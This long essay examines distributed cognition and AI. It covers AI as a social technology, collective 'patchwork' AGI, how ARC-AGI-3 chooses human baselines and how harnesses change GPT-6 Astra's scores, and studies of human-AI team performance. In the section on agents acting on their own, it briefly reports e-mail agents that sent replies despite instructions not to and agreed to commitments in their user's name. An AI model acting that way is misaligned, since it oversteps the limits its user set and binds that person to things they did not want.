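If the chart is part of the system, it is hard to say why the people who drew it are not. Latour complains that Hutchins stopped too soon. He points out that engineers and cartographers had put landmarks at the entrance to San Diego harbour to suit the chart, so the sailors on the *Palau* were not comparing it with untouched nature. In *The Technology of Team Navigation*, a discussion on a forum for mariners, a commenter recognised the navigation procedure from US Navy ships of the 1970s and 1980s, but pointed out that Hutchins's 1990 article on it leaves out a second team, which plotted the position by radar at the same time as a comparison and a backup.

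Astronomers have used a cluster of galaxies about two billion light years away as a lens, because its gravity bends and magnifies the light of galaxies behind it. Giere argued that if the telescope and its users formed a mind, that mind might have to extend to the cluster. He took this as another reason not to call the system a mind.

Hollan and colleagues offer something close to a rule. They include whatever plays a functional role in the process, wherever it is. This includes a chart that surveyors made decades earlier but excludes a sailor who has only brought coffee to the bridge. A stricter rule would include only things that would change the answer if they changed. Moving the lighthouse symbol on the chart by 100 yards shifts the fix, while repainting the bridge does not. This test excludes a great deal, but it sets no outer limit, because it would still admit the surveyors, the makers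 of the compass and the instructors who trained the crew.

Hutchins wrote in 2007 that the unit of analysis "should not be set a priori" and should depend on what one wants to explain. For some questions the right boundary is a person's skin, and for others a whole person is too large a unit. The boundary is wrong when it cuts through the interactions that would explain the result. Similarly, an ecologist counting the fish in a lake may need to study only the lake, but one explaining why it is full of algae may have to include the farms upstream.

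The approach therefore gives no general rule for drawing boundaries, but some boundaries are clearly better than others for a given question. If the plotter misread the log, an investigator can explain the bad position fix by studying the plotter and the log. But if the chart shows a rock in the wrong place, the investigator has to look at the survey behind the chart.

This freedom becomes a weakness when people choose the boundary after seeing the result. They could credit the cockpit system with every safe landing and blame a pilot for every wrongly set bug, and no observation would count against them. Anyone comparing two systems should therefore say in advance what belongs to each, as a tester should when scoring an AI model with its harness. Even then, two investigators of the same accident may reasonably draw different boundaries. After a ship runs aground, engineers who want to prevent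 a repeat would examine the chart, the training and the layout of the bridge, while a court deciding whom to punish would have to find a person who could have acted differently.

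## AI seen as part of a society rather than as a single mind

Hutchins counted a ship's charts and compasses as parts of a system that thinks, and the cognitive scientist Don Norman would now add AI to such systems. In *Beyond Human Categories*, Norman writes that "we are asking the wrong questions" when we ask whether AI is intelligent or conscious. He argues that scientists cannot answer these questions even for people, and that the questions are about people and animals, whereas AI came about through a completely different process. He recommends treating AI as one of many sources in a system of distributed cognition, and checking its output as one would any other source's.

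Neither argument rules out comparing AI with people. Birds and aeroplanes also came about in very different ways, but anyone can compare their speeds. Norman himself compares AI with people when he calls it a specialist in everything, because a specialist knows much more about a subject than most people do. His arguments count against vague questions about what AI is, but a tester can compare AI and human scores on a list of tasks without a theory of consciousness.

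Researchers who share Norman's approach often combine three claims: that today's models are a technology like print or markets, that engineers should try to build better markets and institutions instead of an artificial person, and that advanced intelligence will consist of many agents and people. These claims are independent, so someone could accept the first and still expect a later machine to be a single mind.

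### Summaries that other people act on

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, compare language and image models with earlier inventions instead of with people. They argue that large models are both a cultural technology like print, which changes how people pass on what they know, and a social technology like a market, which coordinates people who have never met.

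Social technologies rely on summaries. Suppose a drought ruins part of the wheat harvest. The price of flour rises, and a baker in another country who has not heard of the drought uses less flour. As the economist Friedrich Hayek argued, buyers need to know only the price. But the price is a lossy summary, meaning that nobody can recover everything that produced it from the price alone. A war could have raised it by the same amount. Election results and gross domestic product are also lossy.

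A language model is a lossy summary of an enormous amount of text. Shalizi (2025), in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*, explains that the model estimates a probability distribution over sequences of words, and that a prompt selects which part of the distribution to sample. Someone who asks for a job application letter therefore draws on letters that thousands of earlier applicants wrote. To answer a request that never appeared in its training text, the model has to treat it like similar requests, and so ignores some of the differences between them.

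Shalizi borrows the historian Jacques Barzun's distinction between intelligence, which belongs to one person and dies with them, and intellect, which a community stores and can hand down. For example, millions of people who could never have invented the alphabet have learned to use it. Shalizi expects large models to give people access to stored intellect, not creative intelligence.

A summary can leave out important information. Before the financial crisis of 2008, central banks watched a few key variables and paid little attention to the housing market, where trouble was building. Farrell and Shalizi develop this point in *AI as social technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) and add that a summary can also shift money and power from one group to another. They use an example from the historian William Cronon. In nineteenth-century Chicago, merchants sorted grain into broad grades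 so that buyers no longer had to inspect every load. This helped trade, but it also let the owners of grain elevators, who bought from farmers, profit by mixing grain of different quality.

In a made-up example, the top grade allows up to 2% dirt and sells for $1.00 a bushel, while the next grade sells for $0.80. One farmer brings 100 bushels with 1% dirt, and another brings 50 bushels with 4%. The grain elevator's owner pays them $100 and $40, then mixes the two loads. The mixture contains 2% dirt, so all 150 bushels sell at the top price for $150. The extra $10 comes from the difference between 1% and 2% dirt, which the grade does not record. The owner keeps it, although the first farmer grew the cleaner grain.

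Language models tend to be most accurate in situations common in their training text and least accurate in rare ones. A benefits office that used a model to summarise applications might therefore lose the unusual detail that should decide a case. People can also try to influence the summary. Chinese leaders have judged provincial officials by figures such as GDP growth, and officials responded by manipulating the figures. If the leaders relied on reports from a language model instead, Farrell and Shalizi expect officials to manipulate the documents it summarises. They decline to predict which side would gain.

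They also reject the idea that AGI could replace a bureaucracy by carrying out its leaders' wishes more efficiently. Officials often have to choose between aims that have no common measure. In the 1930s, for example, the Work Projects Administration, an American jobs agency, had to balance stimulating the economy against helping unemployed people immediately. More computing power does not reveal the right balance. This is a good argument against expecting an objectively correct answer from a machine, but it doesn't show that a machine would strike the balance worse than officials, who have no common measure either.

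One can ask what a model's summaries leave out, and who gains or loses when people act on them, instead of asking whether the model is as intelligent as a person. The question about summaries is easier to make precise for a particular use. The benefits office could have caseworkers mark the decisive facts in 500 applications, count how many of those facts the model's summaries omit, and check whether the omissions fall mainly on one group of applicants. This test would not need a threshold for human-level intelligence, though someone would have to choose the applications and decide which facts are decisive.

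The question is much vaguer when applied to a whole society. Farrell and colleagues ask whether large models will make culture more uniform or more fragmented. They note that nineteenth- and twentieth-century thinkers disagreed similarly about markets and bureaucracies. Max Weber feared that these would make life more uniform, while John Stuart Mill thought trade would expose people to other ways of living. Checking an answer about AI would require specifying whose culture to measure and how.

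### Better markets as the goal

Farrell and colleagues describe what present models are, and an engineer could accept their description and still want to build an artificial person. The machine learning researcher Michael Jordan proposes a different aim in *A Collectivist, Economic Perspective on AI* (2025). He argues that comparing a language model to a culture is as valid as comparing it to a person, and that the best metaphor for emerging AI systems is a market. Its participants, some human and some not, have their own interests and know things that others don't. Jordan thinks engineers should design the market's rules so that these participants do well together.

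Jordan stresses that more data will not solve every problem in such a system, because people may have reasons to withhold or falsify what they know. He gives the example of a buyer who tests products before putting them on the market. The suppliers know which of their products are bad but hope some will pass the tests by mistake.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a supplier pays $10 to enter a product and receives $150 if it passes a test. A bad product passes 5% of the time, so it brings in $7.50 on average and loses money. A good product passes 80% of the time and brings in $120 on average. Suppliers therefore gain by entering only good products. If the buyer raises the reward to $400, a bad product brings in $20 on average, and suppliers gain by entering as many products as they can, good or bad. The test is equally accurate in both cases, but the second contract attracts far more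 bad products. Jordan cites a general theorem that contracts of this kind deter bad products only if the average return on a bad product is no more than a dollar for each dollar staked.

United Masters already runs a market that Jordan, who sits on the company's board, helped to design. It uses machine learning to match musicians with brands that need songs, and a brand pays the musician when it uses a song. More than 1.5 million musicians have signed up, and Jordan presents the market as an AI system that has created jobs. But the number of musicians doesn't show how much they earn, and he doesn't compare their incomes with those of musicians on ordinary streaming services.

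Jordan would replace the question about human-level intelligence with the question of whether one set of rules leaves participants better off than another. Making participants better off can be a practical engineering goal in a small market, where a designer can specify what each participant wants and knows, work out how they would behave under each set of rules, and compare the results.

The designer still needs a way to add up gains to different people. In discussing contracts, Jordan measures social welfare by the total difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they did pay. This gives more weight to people with more money. A rich listener who would pay $100 for a $10 concert ticket adds $90 to the total, while a poor listener who loves music just as much but can afford only $12 adds $2. Using wages as weights in a definition of AGI caused a similar problem.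 Jordan admits that "we are winging it" in AI as a whole, where engineers have no equivalent of the equations that underlie electrical engineering.

Market designers also need to know what individual machines can do. If suppliers acquired an AI that could disguise bad products so that 10% of them passed, each bad product submitted would bring in $15 on average for a $10 fee, and the $150 contract would no longer deter suppliers from submitting them.

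### Models that act on their own

Comparisons with libraries and markets fit a chatbot better than a system that works unaided for hours. Farrell and colleagues wrote in 2025 that large models "simply sample and generate text and images", and that making them bigger would not turn them into agents. Shalizi added that they lack even the kind of goal a thermostat has, and that fearing they would become uncontrollable made about as much sense as having nightmares about library card catalogues going feral.

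Unlike a card catalogue, AI agents can act on a person's behalf. Norman set up agents to sort his e-mail and draft replies, with instructions not to send any. They sent replies anyway, and agreed in his name to things he did not want to do. Other systems have done far more demanding work. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, mentions the conversion of a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in less than two weeks, and AI runs that found nearly a thousand security flaws in Linux, confirmed them and drafted repairs.

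Shalizi's argument relies on the fact that training makes a model reproduce the patterns in its training text. But developers also use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results such as correct answers and can move its output away from what people typically write. Shalizi acknowledges in a footnote that developers can aim for a different distribution and that the possibilities are huge.

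In 2026 Farrell and Shalizi still called it a category error to regard large models as "self-motivated agents in the making". They cited research suggesting that models become less coherent as they reason for longer. The word "self-motivated" makes their claim easier to defend, because a system can pursue a goal that someone gave it without having motives of its own. The actions of such a system still matter to the person using it, for example if it sends the wrong e-mail.

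A thing can also be both a technology and an agent. A company, for example, is a technology people invented to coordinate their work, and it can sign contracts and sue. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) calls language models "a new kind of social actor" because their outputs shape what people do, but adds that this does not imply consciousness or moral agency. *Amplifying Human Creativity and Problem Solving with AI Through Generative Collective Intelligence* (Kehler, Page and colleagues, 2025) gives AI two roles in group decisions: taking part in the discussion and organising what the group has learned. The cultural-technology thesis therefore still explains well where a model's knowledge comes from, but it is a poor guide to what the model can do.

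The thesis also can't show that questions about AGI are a distraction. Farrell and colleagues accept that an artificial system could in principle have all the abilities of an intelligent agent, but set this possibility aside because they think present systems are very far from it. That is a claim about what individual machines can do, so testing it requires the kind of measurement that AGI researchers attempt. The answer matters a great deal. In *Understanding AI as a social technology*, Farrell writes that effects on institutions look like "irrelevant froth" to anyone convinced by forecasts such as *AI 2027*, for whom the real question is whether humans will survive the next couple of decades.

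### Many agents instead of one mind

Even if AI systems act on their own, the most capable ones may not be single minds. In 2019 the engineer Eric Drexler proposed a model called comprehensive AI services, in which superintelligent abilities come from coordinating many services, each limited to particular tasks. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) describe a similar possibility, "patchwork AGI", for today's agents. They define AGI as a system that can do any task people routinely do, and suggest that a network of agents might reach this level before any of its members does.

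Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a network of agents producing a financial report. One agent plans the work and asks a second to search for news and company filings. A third extracts the figures from the filings, and a fourth runs code to analyse trends. The first agent then writes the summary. They expect such networks to grow for economic reasons, because the most powerful model is too expensive for most jobs and a cheaper specialist is often good enough. AGI would then be a "state of affairs" in an economy of agents, and might have no clear date of arrival. They expect networks to grow slowly if connecting agents remains expensive, and perhaps very fast if common technical standards make it almost free.

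In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) go further and predict that the idea of a single, giant artificial mind is almost certainly wrong, because earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social organisation, such as language, writing and bureaucracy. A Sumerian scribe, for example, could keep grain accounts without understanding what the system did for the economy. James Evans also co-wrote the 2025 paper that compared large models with print and markets. In the 2026 paper, he and his new co-authors expect billions of people to interact with hundreds of billions of AI agents, which they are willing to call minds.

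Part of their evidence comes from a study that Evans and Agüera y Arcas had worked on, of two models that write out their reasoning before they answer, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. Each model's reasoning often took the form of a debate in which different voices questioned and corrected one another. The researchers report that experiments strengthening this pattern showed it was partly responsible for the models' better results on hard problems. This supports the view that argument improves reasoning. But if one model can hold the debate by itself, advanced intelligence may not need many separate agents.

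Adding agents can also make results worse. In *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*, Liu (2026) simulated 8,000 tasks under seven ways of organising agents, and recorded real language-model agents doing work such as software repair and legal review. Arrangements that copied human teams often did worse when information was lost between agents, when agents that made the same mistakes debated one another, or when the results needed a lot of checking. Arrangements in which agents shared a lasting record of the task did better. Liu offers these results as evidence of how such problems arise, not as an estimate for AI agents in general.

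Liu scores each arrangement by

efficiency = quality × chance of success ÷ (1 + λ × cost)

where λ (lambda) sets how much cost matters. Suppose a single agent has a quality of 0.8, a success rate of 0.8 and a cost of 0.2, while a committee of agents has 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8. (These numbers are invented.) If λ is 1, the single agent scores 0.53 and the committee 0.43. If λ is 0.25, the committee leads by 0.64 to 0.61. Whether the collective beats the individual therefore depends partly on how much the user minds the expense.

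Copies of the same model make the comparison even harder. Tomašev and colleagues see an advantage in using them, because copies are less likely to pursue conflicting aims. Liu warns that agents with correlated errors can repeat the same mistake and appear to have agreed independently. Both effects could occur in the same network, so the number of agents alone is a poor measure of its capability.

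These researchers ask which tasks a network can do that none of its members can do alone. Tomašev and colleagues propose a test based on this question. Under their test, a patchwork AGI has emerged when a network routinely does such tasks across enough areas to meet a threshold for general intelligence. Like other definitions of AGI, the test needs a list of areas and a threshold.

The result also depends on which agents have which tools. The planning agent in the example may be unable to write the financial report alone only because the other agents have the search engine, the document reader and the means to run code. If a developer gives it all three, it may be able to do the whole job. In that case, the network no longer does anything that one of its members couldn't do alone, although it can still produce exactly the same report.

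A comparison between a network and its best member is easier to define than a claim of human-level intelligence. A tester can fix the tasks, tools and budget, run both, and compare the results without recruiting people. The comparison shows whether coordination helps, but not whether the network has reached a human level.

### Collectives without people

A collective need not include people. Evans and colleagues write that "humans remain in the loop", and they want institutions in which people and AI systems check one another. They compare this to a court, which works because the roles of judge, attorney and jury are well defined, whoever fills them. But if only the roles matter, machines could eventually fill them all. Keeping people in such institutions would be a political choice, because the theory that intelligence is social does not require it.

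Tomašev and colleagues consider possible fully automated firms, as well as networks that hire people for narrow jobs, such as physical work, while machines set the aims and coordinate everything. They would still call such a network a patchwork AGI "in a weaker sense". A person in it might do one small part of the work and have no say in its purpose, whereas people on Hutchins's ship could understand the procedure and correct it.

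Genewein and colleagues, who include Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, measure AGI against an individual and artificial superintelligence (ASI) against a society. They define AGI as a system that performs at roughly the human median on most cognitive tasks. An ASI must outperform large, well-coordinated groups of human experts in virtually every field. As a rough standard, they imagine tens of thousands of experts spending ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010.

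Researchers have discussed four routes from AGI to ASI, which could overlap: scaling up existing methods, finding new ones, using AI to improve AI, and connecting large numbers of agents. In the last route, the superintelligence is a collective, and a single human-level machine is one component of it. Someone who expects this has reason to measure both the individual agents and the collective, because the collective's abilities depend on what each agent can do and how well the agents work together.

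Genewein and colleagues also consider a definition that needs no separate human score. A system would count as an ASI if it performed virtually the same alone as with the help of a large group of people. This comparison measures what people still add to the system, which is close to what researchers in distributed cognition would want to know. Genewein and colleagues prefer their other definition, partly because this one could set a much higher bar if people keep finding ways to use AI to extend their own abilities. They also warn against concluding that people would be obsolete once they could add no more cognitive work, because people would still have to direct the system towards results they find worthwhile.

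## Which humans and which tools count in the comparison

Anyone who compares a machine with humans, whether one person or a whole society, has to choose the people and decide what each side may use. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, has made these choices in public. It launched its newest benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, in March 2026. Since then it has changed the human baseline, released data on its human testers and published two very different scores for GPT-6 Astra.

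### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell, but nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (Liu, Warrier and colleagues, 2026) catalogues the rules of the 25 public games. In BP35, for example, the player moves upwards when gravity points up, and can click on a green support to remove it. Players have to discover such rules by trying things, and later levels combine them. Nothing happens between turns, so fast reflexes don't help. The games contain no words, numbers or cultural symbols, in keeping with Chollet's view that tests should assume only what people are born with.

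ARC Prize set the human baseline by testing 486 members of the public in San Francisco, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark. ARC Prize did not select them for any skill or training. In a 90-minute session, each person tried about nine games, once each, for up to half an hour per game. They received $115 to $140 for attending and $5 for every game they finished. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it only if at least two of them completed every level.

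### From the second-best player to the median

For each level that a machine completes, it scores

(h / a)²

where h is the human baseline, measured in actions, and a is the number of actions the machine took. ARC Prize counts only moves in the game as actions, so a machine can reason for as long as it likes between moves without losing points. If it needs twice as many actions as the baseline, it scores 25%, whereas a simple ratio would give it 50%. ARC Prize squares the ratio to penalise machines that blindly try everything. No level can score more than 115%. (The formula in the paper puts this limit inside the square, which would allow 132%, but the paper's text and the online documentation both give 115%.)

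Later levels count for more. In a game with six levels, the first has 1/21 of the weight and the last has 6/21, so a machine that completes only the first five can score at most 71%. To save money, ARC Prize stops a machine once it has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level. A level therefore scores at least 4% if the machine completes it and nothing otherwise.

The choice of h can change a score greatly. In an invented example, ten people try a level and five complete it, in 9, 10, 16, 22 and 40 actions. A machine completes it in 20. At launch, ARC Prize used the second-best player as the baseline, so h would have been 10 and the machine would have scored 25%. In April 2026 it switched to the median of the players who completed the level, which makes h 16 and raises the machine's score to 64%. The machine did better than seven of the ten people, since two took more actions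 and five never finished. It still scores below 100% because the median leaves out the five who never finished.

*Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives two reasons for changing the scoring rules. On at least one level, an unlucky early choice could put the lowest action count out of reach, so comparing players with the second-best run partly measured luck. The old rules also limited each level's score to 100%, so a player who easily beat the baseline on every level but one still finished below 100% overall. ARC Prize raised the limit to 115% so that strong results on other levels could make up for a weak one.

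The leading models scored below 1% under both sets of rules. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the March scores, and the revised paper gives the April ones. Between the two, Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 0.25% to 0.50%, moving from third place to first. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview rose from 0.37% to 0.40% and Grok 4.20 from zero to 0.10%, while GPT-5.4 fell from 0.26% to 0.20%. The median is never a stricter baseline than the second-best result, so switching to it can't explain GPT-5.4's fall. Something else must have changed too, perhaps the runs that ARC Prize scored.

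Critics of the March version objected that the second-best of ten people is not a typical human. The April version largely answers this, but not The Decoder's objection that ARC Prize measures humans and machines on different scales. ARC Prize's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two people finished each one, whereas a machine's percentage also depends on how efficiently it played.

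Another complaint is that the score combines completion and efficiency, which a reader may want to know separately. In a game with six levels, a machine that completes all of them with twice the baseline number of actions scores 25%. One that matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores higher, at 29%. ARC Prize publishes replays that would show the difference, but few people who see a headline score will watch them.

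### What "100% solvable by humans" means

ARC Prize's data on the public games show how much the two scales differ. People finished 145 of their 342 attempts at these 25 games, or 42%. All ten people who played r11l finished it, but only two of 14 finished BP35. The private games, which ARC Prize uses for official scores, are harder.

The data also put an upper limit on the testers' average score. In the game FT09, four of the ten players completed all six levels, one completed three, two completed two, one completed one, and two completed none. However efficiently they had played, their average score could not have exceeded 46%. For the other four public games that exactly ten people played, the same calculation gives limits from 44% to 100%. A model's score would be much easier to interpret alongside the testers' average score under the same rules.

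The rule for keeping games also doesn't guarantee that most people can finish them. If only one person in ten could finish a game, there would still be a 26% chance that at least two out of ten testers would finish it. ARC Prize tested 414 candidate games, so some that are hard for most people may well have passed.

On the other hand, the testers may have been able to do better than they did. Half of the unsuccessful attempts lasted less than six minutes, far short of the time limit. ARC Prize paid for each finished game, so people had a reason to abandon a hard one and look for an easier one. ARC Prize excluded the sessions of a few people who skipped rapidly between games, but others may have given up a little early.

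ARC-AGI-2, the previous set of puzzles, led to a similar dispute. ARC Prize's leaderboard listed human performance on it as 100%, meaning that at least two people had solved each puzzle. Critics estimated from a chart in the technical report that, for each puzzle used to score commercial models, about half of the nine or ten people who tried it had failed. By that estimate, an average person would have scored around 50%, which the best models later exceeded. The 98% listed for humans on the first ARC-AGI leaderboard was one person's actual score.

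The 100% figure is useful as evidence that people can solve every puzzle, and the average is useful for showing how a typical person would do. But the 100% belongs to a panel of more than 400 people, which gets credit for a puzzle if any two members solve it, so comparing one model with that figure compares an individual with a group.

Other benchmarks choose their humans differently. *VISTA* (2026), which presents a harness for visual games, compares its results with human figures from three benchmarks, and reaching "human level" on each would mean matching a quite different group. The ARC-AGI-3 figure is the median for people who completed each level. The AI GameStore figure is the median for 106 people recruited online, and the Baby Vision figure comes from 16 adults who all had at least a bachelor's degree.

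ARC Prize's baselines would be easier to judge if ARC Prize reported their statistical uncertainty, as the STREAM standard requires for chemical and biological tests. For example, only two people completed the last level of BP35, so the baseline there is the slower person's result. A different pair could easily have produced a very different number.

### One model with two harnesses

When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it gave every model the same short prompt and excluded custom harnesses from its official leaderboard. It wanted to measure the model's intelligence rather than that of the engineers who built the harness. To show how much a harness can raise a score, it released one that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

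A less extreme example came from a team at Duke University, whose harness let a model write code to search its record of earlier moves. The harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from zero to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but the model scored zero on BP35 with or without it. ARC Prize concluded that carefully built harnesses don't reliably help with games their builders haven't seen. Chollet added that a general intelligence shouldn't need special help with a task that ordinary people can do without any.

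Critics replied that the rule was odd because a company could build tools into its own service, where ARC Prize would not see them, but a user could not add the same tools from outside. The rule makes more sense as a ban on help designed for these games than as a ban on tools. ARC Prize expected the best general ideas from harnesses to end up inside commercial models.

By September 2026 ARC Prize was testing GPT-6 Astra in two ways. The Standard harness lets Astra carry forward notes that it selects. The Provider Adapter, which uses features that OpenAI designed for long conversations, also preserves Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the conversation when it gets long. ARC Prize ran both on the semi-private games at six settings of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

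| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Rounded cost, Standard harness | Rounded cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

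Reasoning effort matters a great deal with the Standard harness but hardly at all with the Provider Adapter. With the Standard harness, Astra oddly does better with no reasoning effort than with a little. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scores 34 points higher with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. The Provider Adapter also costs less at every setting. Where Astra solved the same game at the same effort with both, it used about half as many tokens (the small units of text that models process) with the Provider Adapter.

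On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8%. Many news reports instead compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which came from a different harness. TNW admitted that it had made this mistake. The improvement is still very large, but part of the reported jump came from the change of harness.

ARC Prize publishes the Standard harness score to compare models from different companies under the same minimal conditions. It believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. It also publishes the Provider Adapter score to show how well a model does with the features its own developer built for it.

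It is less clear which harness gives the fairer comparison with people. People remember why they pressed a key, so preserving Astra's reasoning between moves arguably brings it closer to the testers' situation. The Provider Adapter also relies on general features that any developer can use, unlike a harness built around particular games. But neither harness matches the human test exactly, because the testers had no scratch pad, while Astra could keep written notes even with the Standard harness.

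With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The baseline for each level is the median among testers who completed it. Many testers never completed the later levels, so Astra did better than ARC Prize's summary suggests when it compares Astra with the "median tested human". ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than machines, even if machines learned to finish the games.

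People are still much cheaper than Astra. Astra's best run cost about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 per game they attempted, before bonuses. Most of the $13 paid for the testers' time. ARC Prize estimates that electricity equal to the energy their brains used would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game. Whether Astra has reached human efficiency therefore depends on whether one counts moves, wages or energy.

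ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. It warned at the launch that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, and it notes that the games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of the real world. This fits its definition of AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A machine that fails at the games does not meet that definition, but success shows only that it can learn games of this kind.

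### Tools that the model wrote

In a third setup, called PRO-LONG, Astra could also write and run its own programs. For TU93, a maze game with guards and moving patrols, it first wrote a program to find routes. It later added programs to handle combat, predict the patrols' movements, and check its predictions against what happened on the screen. ARC Prize describes the results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, since the human testers could not run code.

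Astra wrote the tools itself. When an engineer writes a program to solve a puzzle, Chollet credits the engineer rather than the program, and here Astra is the engineer. This is a good reason to treat PRO-LONG differently from a harness full of human strategies. But Astra still had a computer to run its programs on, and the people it would be compared with did not.

Giving both sides the same tools would not make them play in the same way. Liu and colleagues asked 64 people to think aloud as they played the public games, and compared 144 successful runs with the records of language models. In half of their runs, people described at least one rule roughly, such as by saying that an enemy "follows" the player. Models using three custom harnesses did so in only 14% of their successful runs, and sometimes recorded exact coordinates instead. The difference may be partly because the people spoke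 while the models wrote. Liu and colleagues also used GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the classification, although they found few errors in the samples they checked.

A tester can make a fair comparison in at least three ways, depending on what should count as the machine and what should count as the human.

- **Unaided with unaided.** The person works without notes or a computer, and the model has only what it needs to take part. Since the model can't play without a harness, the tester has to decide which parts of the harness correspond to a person's eyes, hands and memory, and which are extra tools.

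- **Equipped with equipped.** If Astra may write programs, the people should be able to as well. But most members of the public can't program, so giving them a code interpreter would help very little. The tester would have to recruit programmers or train the participants first. Engelbart included training in his unit for the same reason.

- **Organisation with organisation.** Some harnesses for ARC-AGI-3 use several agents. In one by the company Symbolica, a central agent makes the plan while others work on parts of the problem and report back. A fair human counterpart would be a team whose members can talk to one another. If engineers adjust the harness between games, they belong to the machine's side, and the tester should count their time.

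Whether a machine counts as human-level can depend on whether it is compared with one person or a group. If five people each have a 40% chance of finishing a game and try it independently, the chance that at least one of them finishes is 92%. A machine that finishes 80% of such games does better than each person but worse than the group, if the group needs only one success. Running five copies of the machine doesn't help if they all fail on the same games.

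Even someone who only wants to know whether a machine has reached human level therefore has to choose a unit of analysis. Hutchins could choose his to suit what he wanted to explain, but a tester has to choose one for the machine and one for the humans, and justify comparing them. ARC Prize's published claims already involve several units: a model with one of two harnesses, a model with programs it wrote, the median of the people who completed a level, and a panel whose members together solved every game.

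## Whether more capable machines make more capable teams and firms

If a machine's scores reliably predicted how well people do with its help, it would matter less whether testers measured the machine or the team. An employer could buy the model with the best benchmark results, and a government could use the same results to forecast economic growth. If the scores don't predict this, researchers have to study the teams and firms themselves.

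A simple calculation shows why they might not. Suppose a firm takes 100 days to deliver a product and spends 40 of them writing code. A machine that makes this ten times faster cuts the 40 days to 4, so the firm now needs 64 days and delivers 1.56 times as fast. If the machine made coding a thousand times faster, the firm would still need just over 60 days, and the gain would be only 1.67. In general, making a share s of the work k times faster speeds up the whole by

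1 / (1 − s + s/k)

Computer engineers know this formula as Amdahl's law. Once k is large, a firm gains far more by giving the machine other parts of the work than by buying a faster one. A machine that did 80% of the work ten times faster would make delivery 3.6 times faster.

The formula assumes that the rest of the work stays the same. But a firm might drop some planning because code has become quick to rewrite, or spend longer checking code that nobody on the team wrote, so the real gain could be above or below 1.56.

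### Pairs of people and machines

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI alone, and the two together. The paper reports differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23).

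These averages combine opposite results. The combination of person and AI beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). One set of experiments used the same design for several tasks, with participants seeing the AI's answer before giving their own.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together | If people always knew whom to trust |
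|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% | 88% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% | 95% |

The AI was equally accurate on both tasks, so its accuracy could not have predicted the combined results. The last column gives the calculated share of cases in which at least one of the two, the person or the AI, would be right if their errors were unrelated. People working with the AI came close to this limit on the birds, but on the hotel reviews they did worse than if they had accepted all its answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it.

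Most of this evidence predates today's language models. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, and only three experiments divided the task between the person and the AI in advance. About 85% of the results came from choices between fixed options. On tasks such as writing, people and AI together slightly outperformed the better of the two alone (g = 0.19), but there were too few results to rule out chance.

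### Experienced programmers

More recent evidence comes from programming. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial with 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI tools for each one. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer when they could use AI.

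These developers knew their projects unusually well, and the projects had strict standards, so the result is weak evidence about a beginner starting a new program. But it shows that even experts can misjudge whether a tool is helping them. A firm that measured the benefits of AI by surveying its staff could make the same mistake.

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the ten developers who returned from the first trial, and by 4% for the newcomers. Neither estimate rules out a small slowdown. METR considers the data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had kept some tasks out of the trial for this reason. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours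 without it.

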